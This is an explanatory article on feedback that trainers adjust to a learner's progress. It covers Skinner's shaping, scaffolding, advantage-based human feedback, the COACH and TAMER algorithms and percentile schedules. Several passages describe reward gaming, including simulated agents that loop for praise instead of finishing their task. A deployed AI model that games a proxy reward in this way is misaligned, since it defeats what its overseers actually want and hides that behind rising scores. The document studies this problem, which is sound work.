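# Human-Adjusted Reward Signals: Matching Feedback to a Learner's Performance, and How It Can Be Gamed

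## What is a human-adjusted reward signal?

A human-adjusted reward signal is feedback that an overseer changes as a learner gets better or worse at its task. The learner may be a pigeon, a child or a computer program. The overseer is the person who supplies the reward, or a system acting for that person; in much work from 2025 and 2026, a language model revises the reward. The reward is "adjusted" because it depends on the learner's current performance. Suppose a tennis coach praises any serve that clears the net in March, but by May praises only serves that land in the box. She has adjusted the reward if she made the change because the pupil improved, but not if she was following a schedule she set in advance.

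### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards. For example, a robot (the agent) might stand at a fork in a corridor, with its charging dock to the left and a dead end to the right. The robot's policy is the probability with which it currently chooses each action in each situation, such as 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right at the fork. The reward is a number it receives after an action, in this case 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for anything else.

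Rewards that come later usually count for less. Discounting means multiplying a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive one step after the choice are worth 9 at the moment of choosing. The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of all the reward to come:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The action value Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy from then on. Here Q(left) = 9 and Q(right) = 0. The value V is the return the agent can expect before it chooses an action, which is the average of the action values weighted by the policy's probabilities. Here V = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5. The advantage, A = Q − V, measures how much better an action is than the agent's average choice. Turning left has an advantage of 4.5, and turning right has an advantage of −4.5.

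After more practice, the robot turns left nine times in ten. The reward for reaching the dock is still 10 and Q(left) is still 9, but V has risen to 8.1, so the advantage of turning left has shrunk to 0.9. Turning left is now a much smaller improvement on what the robot would have done anyway. A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would praise the left turn warmly at first and hardly at all later. Experiments are needed to show whether people do this.

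A person's feedback can be a direct label on what an agent has just done, rather than a reward in the strict sense. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treated it this way in TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance with a button. They reasoned that an attentive person has already thought about an action's long-term effects before pressing. Their agent therefore learns to predict the person's response to each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, instead of adding up discounted future approval. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that the labels change over time, because a trainer will probably expect more for the same approval as the policy improves.

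### Shaping by successive approximations

The "shaping" in their title comes from animal training, particularly the work of the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. His simplest demonstration used a hungry pigeon in a box with a food tray that the experimenter could open electrically. The experimenter looks across the bird's head at a scale on the far wall, notes the head's usual height, and picks a line that it rarely reaches. Each time the head rises above the line, the experimenter opens the tray at once. The head soon crosses that line more often, and it also starts to reach heights that the experimenter has not yet rewarded. The method works because the experimenter can then raise the line to a height that the bird almost never reached before. After a minute or two, the head seldom drops below the first line.

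Getting a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall takes more stages. The experimenter first gives food when the bird turns slightly toward the spot from anywhere in the box, then only when it moves toward the spot, and then only when it reaches positions closer and closer to the spot. After that, the bird must move its head forward to earn food, and finally it must touch the spot with its beak. Skinner said the whole procedure takes two or three minutes with a bird already used to the box. An experimenter who simply waited for a complete peck might wait hours, days or weeks, because the initial probability of a peck can be at or near zero. Skinner conceded that the process is not fully continuous, because the peck itself usually appears all at once, as a movement the bird already has. The early stages bring the bird to the spot but don't build the peck.

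At each stage, the trainer also stops rewarding some behaviour that earned food a moment ago. Unrewarded behaviour dies out, which psychologists call extinction, and a pigeon in this position may turn from the task, cooing and flapping its wings. This is a good reason to keep the steps small, so that some of what the bird already does still earns food. Never raising the standard also holds a learner back, as in Skinner's example of the indulgent parent who goes on rewarding baby talk into the child's adolescence.

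Skinner had written about the method for years before he carried it out by hand. In his earlier experiments, the apparatus had delivered the food. According to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first used the method by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, where he and two students taught a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley. The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in an article Skinner wrote for *Scientific American*. Zoos have since used the technique to take blood samples from grizzly bears and to get antelope to walk into crates, according to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*.

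The 1951 article claimed that anyone could teach a dog to lift its head high by sighting on a line across the room and gradually raising the line. *LOOK* magazine asked for proof. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson (2001) describes how a reporter brought Skinner a young Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to make her run up the wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall so that he could judge the height of her head, then rewarded her for reaching higher and higher stripes. Within twenty minutes she was running up the wall. Looking at the photographs half a century later, Peterson thought that Agnes was jumping at the stripes. If so, the trainer's measuring marks had become the dog's target. This is an interpretation of old photographs, not an experiment, and Peterson points out that Dalmatians jump readily anyway. Still, it is an early hint of a problem that recurs with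 every kind of learner. Anything that regularly accompanies the reward can come to steer the behaviour, including the overseer's means of measuring it.

"Shaping" can mean rewarding successive approximations to a target. In reinforcement learning, it has also acquired a narrower sense. Knox and Stone note that it often means adding an extra signal to the reward the environment already supplies, so that the agent receives one combined number. The extra signal provides intermediate rewards that lead toward the target.

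### Scaffolding and its removal

Education has a version of this idea, which Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) named scaffolding in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*. In their study, a tutor helped 30 children, aged three to five, fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid. The tutor let the children work independently as far as possible, offered verbal help first, and stepped in physically only when words failed. The tutor decided what to do next based on each child's success or failure. The aim was to help the child do something "beyond his unassisted efforts".

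Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, returned to that study because he thought the word "scaffolding" was being used too loosely. In his view, scaffolding requires continually diagnosing what the learner can do, giving help that fits the diagnosis, and gradually withdrawing that help, which later writers called fading. He regards fading as essential. If the support is never withdrawn, the person and the support are doing the task together, and it makes little sense to call the support a step toward doing it alone. Much of the educational software Pea reviewed failed this test because it offered prompts without assessing the individual pupil.

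In *The Why?*, a keynote he first gave in 2002, Wood (2021) described the strain that fading puts on tutors, who must hold back from doing what they have just suggested. His best example of someone managing it was a six-year-old girl. She and a boy had to decide whether they had enough money for an eraser, and the boy came up short because he counted a ten-pence coin as one. The girl picked up the coin, said "ten", and counted on from there through the pennies. When she handed him the coin, she started him off and then stopped. The next day he could do a range of such tasks on his own. Wood added that the researchers had picked children on the verge of the discovery, and that most of the other young helpers were far less skilful. More generally, he reported that a learner's chances of later managing new tasks alone depended on how closely the tutor's help had followed the learner's performance.

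Strictly, a scaffold changes the help a learner gets, while shaping changes what earns a reward. Both fit the demand to the learner's present level, and both require the overseer to remove any temporary help or rewards later. For example, the trainer has to stop feeding the pigeon for merely turning toward the spot at some point, or the pigeon will keep doing only that.

### What an overseer can change

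Skinner's instructions for the dog contain two adjustments. Raising the line on the wall changes the standard, the level of performance the dog must reach to earn its reward. Once the head is high enough, the trainer begins to reward only clockwise turns made with the head up. This changes the criteria, because the direction of a turn did not previously affect the reward. With language models, the criteria are often a written, weighted list called a rubric, and the usual adjustment is to revise it.

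An overseer can also change the size or sign of the feedback for the same act. The tennis coach may praise a serve in March, nod at the same serve in May and criticize it in June, without setting any pass mark. And the overseer can add, shrink or remove intermediate rewards. A robot that never finds its dock might get 1 point at each of several checkpoints, in addition to the 10 for docking, until it learns the way. These adjustments overlap in practice, since a higher pass mark also changes what a given act earns, but they can go wrong in different ways. A badly placed checkpoint can give a robot a reason to drive past it repeatedly, which a pass mark at the dock cannot do.

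Adjusting the reward is different from changing the task. A tutor who gives a child four blocks instead of 21 makes the problem easier, as does an engineer who starts a robot one step from its dock, but the rule for giving reward may be unchanged. To tell the two apart, the overseer can record an attempt and its situation in the first week, then score the recording again in the sixth. If the score differs because the learner has since improved, the overseer has adjusted the reward, whereas if the score is the same and only the problems have become harder, the overseer has changed the task.

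When a reward is adjusted, a chart of training scores can hide learning because the scores reflect both the learner's progress and the overseer's changes to the standard. For example, if a trainer keeps raising the height a pigeon's head must reach to earn food, the pigeon may collect food at a steady rate. A plot of food per minute would then show no learning, even though the bird is holding its head higher and higher. Measuring progress therefore requires a second, fixed measure.

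### Why a fixed standard can teach nothing

Rewards are adjusted because a learner that rarely meets the full standard gets little useful feedback from it. Suppose a learner meets the standard once in 10,000 tries, and that a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The chance of seeing no success in a batch of 100 tries is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, so almost every batch earns only zeros. Some of those tries were surely closer to success than others, but they all earn the same reward. Every action's advantage is then zero, and a learner that relies only on the reward has no basis for changing what it does.

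A trainer can put three easier standards below the full one, spaced so that an untrained learner passes the lowest in one try out of ten, and a learner who has mastered one level passes the next at the same rate. The expected wait for a first success is then 10 tries at each of the four levels, or 40 in all, against 10,000 for a learner who faces only the full standard. Mastering a level takes more than one success, but even at 100 tries per level the total is 400. These figures are idealised, since real skills seldom divide into even steps and mastering an easy version sometimes helps very little with the hard one, but they show why a trainer would use easier standards. The trainer also has to keep raising the standard, because a learner who meets it every time receives only ones, which teach as little as the zeros did.

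### Proxy rewards and the central difficulty

So far we have treated the reward as a direct measure of what the overseer wants, but usually it is only a proxy. A proxy reward is a measured score used in training in place of the real goal, such as the number of right answers when the overseer wants understanding. Reward gaming, also known as reward hacking, is raising the proxy reward without doing what the overseer wants. Suppose a pupil's test score rises from 60 to 90 because the pupil has found out which answers the test repeats. If the pupil understands no more than before, the 30-point gain comes from gaming.

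A learner can game a reward signal without intending to cheat. Pea worried that pupils using heavily structured science software might only be reproducing the forms of scientific reasoning that it prompted. He compared them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his owner. Because the horse's answers were right, nobody could have told from his score alone that he wasn't doing arithmetic.

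An overseer who notices something like this can rewrite the criteria, so adjustment is one remedy for gaming. But it also creates another way to game the reward. A standard that adjusts to the learner can teach it when a fixed one would give it no reward, but the overseer has to watch the learner to decide where to set the standard. Skinner chose his first line by looking at where the pigeon already held its head, so a bird that held its head lower would have got the same food for reaching a lower line. Because the learner's current behaviour helps set its future standard, there is no guarantee that the standard will move toward what the overseer originally wanted. It may settle on whatever the learner already does, or drop to suit a learner that performs badly.

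## Do people adjust their feedback as a learner improves, and how should the learner read it?

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more from an agent as it improves. Ordinary training sessions can't test this, because the agent's behaviour changes at the same time as the trainer's feedback. If the trainer praises the agent less, she may have raised her standard, or she may be responding to different behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to show people the same act by learners with different histories.

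### One step, three kinds of dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did this with a virtual dog. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to train the dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The instructions said that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and gave examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route around them.

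After every step, the participant set a slider running from a mild electric shock and scolding at one end to praise and treats at the other. The experimenters coded the responses from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

The experimenters had programmed the dog's every move, so it wasn't really learning. It crossed the grid three times. On the first two crossings it behaved like a bad, alright or good dog, depending on the participant's group. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The experimenters then compared the feedback for the first step of that crossing, which was the same step in all three groups.

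| Behaviour on the first two crossings | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, while those who had watched a more competent dog tended to scold it. Only the "bad" group differed reliably from the other two (p < 0.01 for each comparison). The gap between the "alright" group (−18.3) and the "good" group (−10.8) may be chance, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people are harder on an alright dog than on a good one.

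Participants also varied more than the averages suggest. Half of the responses in the "bad" group were at 24 or above, but the mean was only 9.8, so some participants must have scolded a dog that was doing better than before. The evidence that this group's average feedback was above zero is fairly weak, since it passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. They also told participants how good the dog was, so the experiment can't show how well people would have judged this themselves. Still, feedback differed greatly between the groups, and an algorithm that assumes a given action always earns the same feedback would misinterpret it.

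### Incentive or message?

A dog owner who gives her dog a biscuit may mean it as an incentive, so that the dog will repeat the act to get another, or as a message that the act was right. Ho, Littman and colleagues investigated which of these people have in mind in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). Ho, Cushman and colleagues reported the same two experiments, along with several new ones, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

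A learner can treat feedback as an incentive and try to collect as much of it as possible over time, or treat it as a message and try to work out what behaviour the trainer wants. The second kind of learner calculates, for each behaviour the trainer might have in mind, how likely she would have been to give the feedback so far, and favours the behaviours that make this feedback most likely. Both learners end up doing the same thing when there is only one act to teach, such as pressing a lever, but they can behave very differently when a task has several steps.

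In these experiments, a dog had to get from the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid to a house in the top-right corner. The correct route was up, up, right, right, and the dog had to stay out of a garden covering the four squares at the bottom right. Suppose a trainer praises every correct step, scolds the dog for going into or through the garden, and praises it for coming out. A dog that wants praise can go up, up and right, then down through the garden and left, back to the start. It collects four praises and two scoldings on each lap and never reaches the house. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that earns net reward on every round without reaching the goal. A trainer who thought of her feedback as an incentive should avoid creating one.

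Most people created such a cycle. In the first experiment, 39 participants each rated 24 isolated moves, which covered every possible move on the grid, and 36 of them created at least one cycle. They can't all have overlooked the problem, because 35 of the 39 also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing. In 2019, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half used a scale with only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used a scale with only scolding and praise. On the physical scale, 36 of 40 people created a cycle, as did 35 of 40 on the verbal scale.

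Participants differed in what they praised, though. About 15 of the original 39 praised correct moves and scolded incorrect ones. Another 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path square, even if it was walking away from the house. This second pattern doesn't match either hypothesis very well. These participants may have been trying to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest of the task.

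The next experiments gave each participant one dog that improved over several days, again according to a fixed programme. Participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average, but their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were much less accurate (0.44). They also gave smaller rewards over time. On a scale where the largest reward was 1, the 37 participants in the shorter version still gave about 0.65 for a correct step along the way after the dog had performed perfectly for two days. In a longer version, 41 other people gave about 0.43 after seven perfect days. By then, the net reward for a lap of the six-step loop was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

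Neither hypothesis predicts this gradual decline. If praise only means "correct", people have no reason to give less of it for the same correct step. If praise is an incentive, they should have been much quicker to remove the praise that would lead a dog astray. Ho and colleagues said in 2015 that their communication model didn't fully explain the decline, and suggested that some teachers try to wean the learner off rewards.

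In the last three experiments, 540 people taught learners that actually responded to their feedback. The learner looked like a dog in two of them, and in the third it was a four-year-old boy who had to get to the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Six algorithms controlled these learners, four that maximised reward and two that inferred the teacher's intention. People taught all six to keep to the path, but only the two that inferred the teacher's intention reliably learned to finish the task. The others went back and forth collecting praise. Participants could see this happening, yet Ho and colleagues found no sign that participants cut the rewards these learners were exploiting. The task could be taught with incentives, since simulated trainers succeeded with all six algorithms when they gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path and punished walking backwards or entering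 the garden.

This is good evidence that people don't design their feedback as a set of incentives, but weaker evidence that they use it purely as communication. Ho and colleagues point out that praise can stand for "correct" only because it is already pleasant, and that people may mix the two uses in everyday life. Children and dogs are also good at maximising rewards, so parents and owners would often fail badly if their children and dogs treated every reward only as an incentive.

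A later experiment complicates the comparison. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs in a row of four squares with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started next to the door, and the participant had to teach it to head for the door from every square. Participants therefore had to get the dog to walk away from the door first, by punishing moves toward it or rewarding moves away from it, and then teach it to do the opposite.

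The easiest learner to teach in this experiment was a reward maximiser with a discount factor of zero, meaning it maximised only the feedback for its latest move. People successfully trained it about half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, which gives future rewards a lot of weight, the success rate fell to between 22% and 25%. The rate was 26% to 33% for two learners that treated feedback as a message about each action. People therefore have trouble teaching reward maximisers that plan ahead to collect more praise, not reward maximisers in general.

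The two message-reading learners may have done worse because they kept a total or an average of all the feedback an action had received, so early feedback was slow to override. The short-sighted learner had a high learning rate, so each new response mostly replaced the old one. Chuang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the feedback each participant had given for a particular move, and none of the simulated learners that received it learned the task. The participants had therefore changed their responses to the same move in a useful order, though the task required this.

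### Why praise tapers off

Before any of these experiments, researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an agent that learned from the users of an online chat room. Its developers ran into difficulties in 2001 because the feedback dwindled. A rising standard would explain the decline, but so would fatigue, since someone tired of pressing a button will press it less often no matter what the agent does.

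The virtual-dog experiment mostly avoids this problem. Everyone had watched the dog cross the grid twice before the step that mattered, so the three groups should have been about equally tired. The slider also returned to "do nothing" before each response. A tired participant might leave it there, but fatigue would be unlikely to make her move it to a scolding.

Fatigue is harder to rule out in the longer experiments by Ho and colleagues, because the dog improved over the same days that participants had to get bored. People who had seen seven perfect days rewarded the dog less than people who had seen two, although it had nothing left to improve. Trainers may need several days of good behaviour to be convinced that the dog really knows its task, or they may have stopped paying much attention.

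A relapse could show whether trainers praise less because the learner has improved or because they are tired. If a trained dog suddenly starts making mistakes again and then corrects one, a trainer who responds to its current ability should praise it more warmly than she did the day before, while a tired trainer should stay lukewarm. Ho and colleagues made the dog relapse on the last day of their longest experiment, but their statistical analysis of the rewards leaves out that day. Fatigue may well explain some of the tapering in long sessions, but it can't explain why people praised and scolded the very same step.

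### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three training strategies that depend on the learner's current policy:

- **Diminishing returns:** the trainer gives less and less praise for a good action as the agent adopts it. This saves her effort, and she doesn't have to announce that training is over.
- **Differential feedback:** the trainer gives stronger feedback for larger changes in the quality of the behaviour, which draws attention to the decisions that matter most.
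- **Rewarding an improvement and later punishing it:** the trainer praises an imperfect action while it is better than what the agent usually does, and criticises it once the agent can do better. The agent always has a direction in which to improve, even if it is nowhere near the target.

They argue that the advantage, A = Q − V, produces all three. Differential feedback follows because a larger improvement has a larger advantage. To see the other two, suppose an agent chooses among three actions whose values stay fixed at 1, 2 and 3 as it learns. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V ≈ 1, so the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1. Once it nearly always takes the best action, V ≈ 3, and the middle action's advantage falls to 2 − 3 = −1.

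| What the agent usually does | V | Worst action (Q = 1) | Middle action (Q = 2) | Best action (Q = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Middle action | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The last column shows diminishing returns, as the reward for the best action falls from +2 when it is a surprise to nothing once it is a habit. The reward falls gradually as the agent improves. If the agent takes the worst action with probability p and the best action the rest of the time, then V = 3 − 2p and the middle action's advantage is 2p − 1. The middle action therefore earns praise while the agent chooses the worst action more than half the time, and criticism once the agent chooses it less than half the time.

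We can compare the column for the middle action with the virtual-dog experiment, where the alright route corresponds to that action. When a dog takes the alright route, the advantage predicts praise if its earlier behaviour was bad, no feedback if it was alright and scolding if it was good. Participants praised the dog in the first case and scolded it in the other two. The advantage therefore correctly predicts the change of sign, but it predicts zero for a dog that repeats its usual alright route, and participants gave that dog −18.3. Perhaps they expected it to have improved by the third crossing and scolded it because it hadn't.

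The advantage also only partly fits the experiments with the improving dog. The advantage of a correct step is zero once a dog always takes it, but people were still giving 0.43 after a week of perfect behaviour. The advantage looks like a reasonable first approximation to human feedback, and a better one than a fixed score for each act, but people seem to keep praising familiar successes for longer than it predicts.

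Human learners sometimes read feedback against the teacher's expectations too. Ho and colleagues describe research by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others in which learners who believed the teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. This makes sense if praise means "better than I expected from you".

### How COACH learns from a trainer

If human feedback is roughly an advantage, an agent can use it directly. This is the idea behind COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built. It adapts a common type of reinforcement learning program, called actor-critic, which has two parts. The actor is the policy, and it chooses what to do. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and reports whether the latest step turned out better or worse than expected. Its report is the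 temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot is at the fork in the corridor, where V = 4.5. It turns left and gets no immediate reward, but it is now one step from a reward of 10. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4.5 = 4.5, which is the advantage of turning left. In general, the error equals the advantage on average if the critic's estimates are right. COACH replaces the critic with a person.

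The agent's policy depends on adjustable numbers, or parameters, written θ (theta). After taking action a in situation s and receiving feedback f, COACH changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇π, is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, and negative feedback the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for how often the agent tries it. If the agent chooses an action one time in ten, the trainer has few chances to respond to it, so each response has to count for more.

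Suppose a single parameter, θ, controls the robot's chance of turning left through the S-shaped logistic curve, with θ = 0 giving a 50% chance. The curve's slope there is 0.25, and dividing it by the chance of turning left, 0.5, gives 0.5. With α = 0.2, one press of "good" after a left turn adds 0.1 to θ, which raises the chance of turning left to about 52.5%. One press of "bad" after a right turn has the same effect, because making right less likely makes left more likely.

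Zero feedback leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. This is sensible whether the trainer is silent because the agent did what she expected or because she has stepped away.

COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for each action satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any amount that is the same for every action in that situation. At the fork, a trainer could give 9 for left and 0 for right, which are the action values, or 4.5 and −4.5, which are the advantages. She could also be grumpier and give 3 and −6. The common amount cancels out on average, because the probabilities of the actions always sum to one, and pushing them all up or down by the same amount can't change them.

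This makes the scolding of the "alright" dog less of a problem for COACH. A participant who lowered their feedback by the same amount for every action would still give COACH usable feedback. The experiment can't show whether people do this, because it compared responses to only one action.

The proof covers an ideal trainer who gives exact advantages, which would require her to see the agent's policy directly. In practice, a trainer estimates the policy by watching the agent, and the participants who tracked their dog's ability seem to have done this well. She would also have to judge the long-term value of each action and express it as a number, but real trainers usually have only a few buttons.

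A working version of COACH needs some more machinery, because robots decide faster than people can react. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to what they see, so the program applied each button press to the action of six steps earlier, a delay of 0.198 seconds. It also kept an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades with time, so that one press could affect several decisions. The trace follows the rule

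e ← λe + ∇π/π

and the feedback then changes the parameters by αfe. The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly the record fades. For ordinary presses worth +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit about every half second. A special press worth +4 used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to fade by half. Each lesson lasted less than two minutes, so a +4 could reward nearly everything the robot had done so far.

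The trainer taught the robot five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder, including following the ball and backing away from it. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used a method from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then gave it a reward of +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

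COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked and which strategies it was meant to support. The trial shows that COACH can run on a real robot with a noisy camera, but not that it would work as well for a trainer without that knowledge.

### What goes wrong when old praise keeps its value

TAMER, the comparison in the robot trial, learned the three simpler behaviours but failed the two that the trainer had to build up from parts. It also tended to forget earlier lessons after learning new ones. TAMER acts on its predictions of the trainer's approval, so it treats each prediction as having one correct value. If the trainer gives less praise for an action than she used to, the program lowers its rating of that action.

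The basic version of TAMER makes no change when the feedback is zero, so silence alone doesn't cause this. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer might have looked away or left, satisfied with the result. Weaker praise does cause it, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, with many rapid presses of the reward button, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

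Suppose TAMER had predicted 10 points for staying and 5 for driving forward. If the trainer then gives 1 point for staying, that is 9 less than predicted, and if the program corrects its prediction by two-thirds of the error, the prediction drops to 4. Driving forward now has the higher prediction, even though the trainer has just praised the robot for staying. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

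MacGlashan and colleagues constructed this case to show the weakness, and Knox and Stone had already recommended learning methods that can follow a changing target. But following the target isn't enough if the trainer gives diminishing returns. In the example with three actions, the advantages in any one row of the table rank the actions correctly, but TAMER can end up comparing numbers from different rows. It may still use the middle action's +1 from when the agent performed badly, while praise for the best action has fallen to 0.2 because the agent now always takes it. TAMER would then rank the middle action above the best one.

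Policy Shaping, a 2013 algorithm also called Advise, treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. (MacGlashan and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated training strategy, in which the trainer praises an action and later punishes it.) If the program assumes that the trainer's feedback is correct 80% of the time, one "good" multiplies the odds that an action is right by four, and one "bad" divides them by four. This works well when the trainer makes occasional mistakes about a fixed target, because the mistakes average out.

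It works badly if she changes her standard on purpose. Suppose she praises the middle action ten times while it is an improvement, then criticises it four times once she expects better from the agent. From the surplus of six "goods", the program calculates odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, that the middle action is correct. She would have to criticise it six more times to bring the odds back to even. Her early praise was sincere, but the program treats "better than before" as "right".

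### Does the learner have to know which kind of feedback it is getting?

A trainer may not follow any one strategy, and the agent can't know in advance what she will do. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines three kinds of feedback she might give: the immediate reward for each step (reward feedback), 1 for the action she wants and 0 for any other (policy feedback), or the advantage.

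The original COACH can settle on the wrong policy because it ignores the discount factor, treating late rewards as if they were worth as much as early ones. For example, an agent might have to choose between 5 points after one step and 6 points after five. With γ = 0.9, the quick reward is worth 4.5 and the slow one about 3.5, but an agent that ignores discounting will wait for the 6. A later version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start of the episode. It also keeps every earlier action in its trace without letting any of them fade.

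With reward feedback, the updates then add up to the same average change as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that increases the probability of actions according to the return that follows them. Advantage feedback also produces this average change. Under the agent's own policy, the advantages of its future actions average out to zero because the better-than-average choices cancel out the worse ones. On average, this leaves only the advantage of the action itself, which is what the update needs.

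The argument for policy feedback is that an agent can earn at most 1 per step, and only the trainer's target policy earns that at every step. This assumes that the rewards continue indefinitely. If the task ends when the agent reaches its goal, the best route may earn less than wandering. With γ = 0.9, a dog that walks straight home in four correct steps earns about 3.4 in total, but one that keeps stepping forward for 1 and back for 0 earns about 5.3 if nobody stops it. So the guarantee doesn't extend to the path-and-garden task unless the dog keeps earning points after it gets home.

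The proofs also assume a consistent trainer, and they show only that the algorithm will reach a local optimum or a saddle point, a policy that some small changes would improve and others would worsen. Under those conditions, E-COACH can learn from any of the three kinds of feedback without being told which it is receiving. But the proofs don't cover a mixture, such as feedback from a person who starts with simple praise for correct actions and drifts toward judging improvement.

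### Learning from pixels, and from old feedback

The TurtleBot trial relied on image features that MacGlashan and colleagues had designed by hand to pick out the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with a neural network that worked from raw images. Its agent, Deep COACH, learned tasks in *Minecraft* from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

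A neural network normally needs many more examples than a person could provide in that time. Arumugam and colleagues first trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct images from the game, so it could pick out useful features before anyone gave it feedback. They also made the agent always take its most probable action, instead of choosing at random according to its policy. This departs from the theory, but trainers find it hard to judge an agent that keeps trying odd combinations of moves.

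The agent also stored each button press with the short run of actions that led up to it, and reused these episodes many times. This lets the agent learn more from each press, which helps because trainers have limited patience. But if feedback depends on the agent's current policy, old feedback may become misleading. The trainer may praise an action in the first minute because it is an improvement, then criticise the same action in the tenth.

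Deep COACH partly corrects for this by multiplying each stored action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the agent used to take the middle action half the time and now takes it one time in twenty, the old praise has only a tenth of its original force. That praise still pushes the agent in the wrong direction, because the correction accounts for changes in the agent's behavior but not in the trainer's opinion of it.

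## Does matching the standard to the learner's level speed up learning?

Trainers tend to praise a learner less for the same act as the learner improves. This may help the learner, or it may be a habit with no benefit. To find out, an experimenter has to adjust the standard by the same rule for one group of learners, then compare their progress with that of a group whose standard stays fixed. Without such a rule, the pace depends on the trainer. Skinner judged by eye when to raise the line for his pigeon, and another trainer might have raised it twice as fast.

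### An exact rule for moving the standard

In 1973, the psychologist John Platt replaced the trainer's eye with a calculation. His method, the percentile schedule, compares each response with the learner's own recent responses. The trainer keeps a record of the last m responses and ranks them from worst to best. She also chooses w, the share of responses that she wants to reward. The next response earns a reward if it beats the one at rank

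k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

Suppose a teacher wants a pupil to work for longer stretches without stopping. The pupil's last ten stretches lasted 35, 60, 20, 45, 90, 30, 25, 75, 40 and 55 seconds, and the teacher wants to reward about half of the stretches to come. Here m = 10 and w = 0.5, so k = 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. There is no rank 5.5, so she rounds down to 5. In order of length, the stretches are

20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 55, 60, 75, 90

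and the fifth is 40 seconds. The next stretch has to last longer than that. If it lasts 50 seconds, the pupil earns the reward, and the teacher adds 50 to her record and deletes the oldest entry, 35. The fifth-shortest stretch is now 45 seconds, so the standard has risen by five seconds.

The formula works because ten stretches divide the scale into 11 gaps: one below the shortest, nine between neighbours and one above the longest. If the pupil's performance doesn't change, the next stretch is equally likely to fall into any of them. Six of the gaps lie above the fifth stretch, so the chance of a reward is 6/11, or about 55%. If the teacher had rounded up to 6, it would have been 5/11, or about 45%. A pupil who is improving will succeed more often than this until the recorded stretches reflect the improvement.

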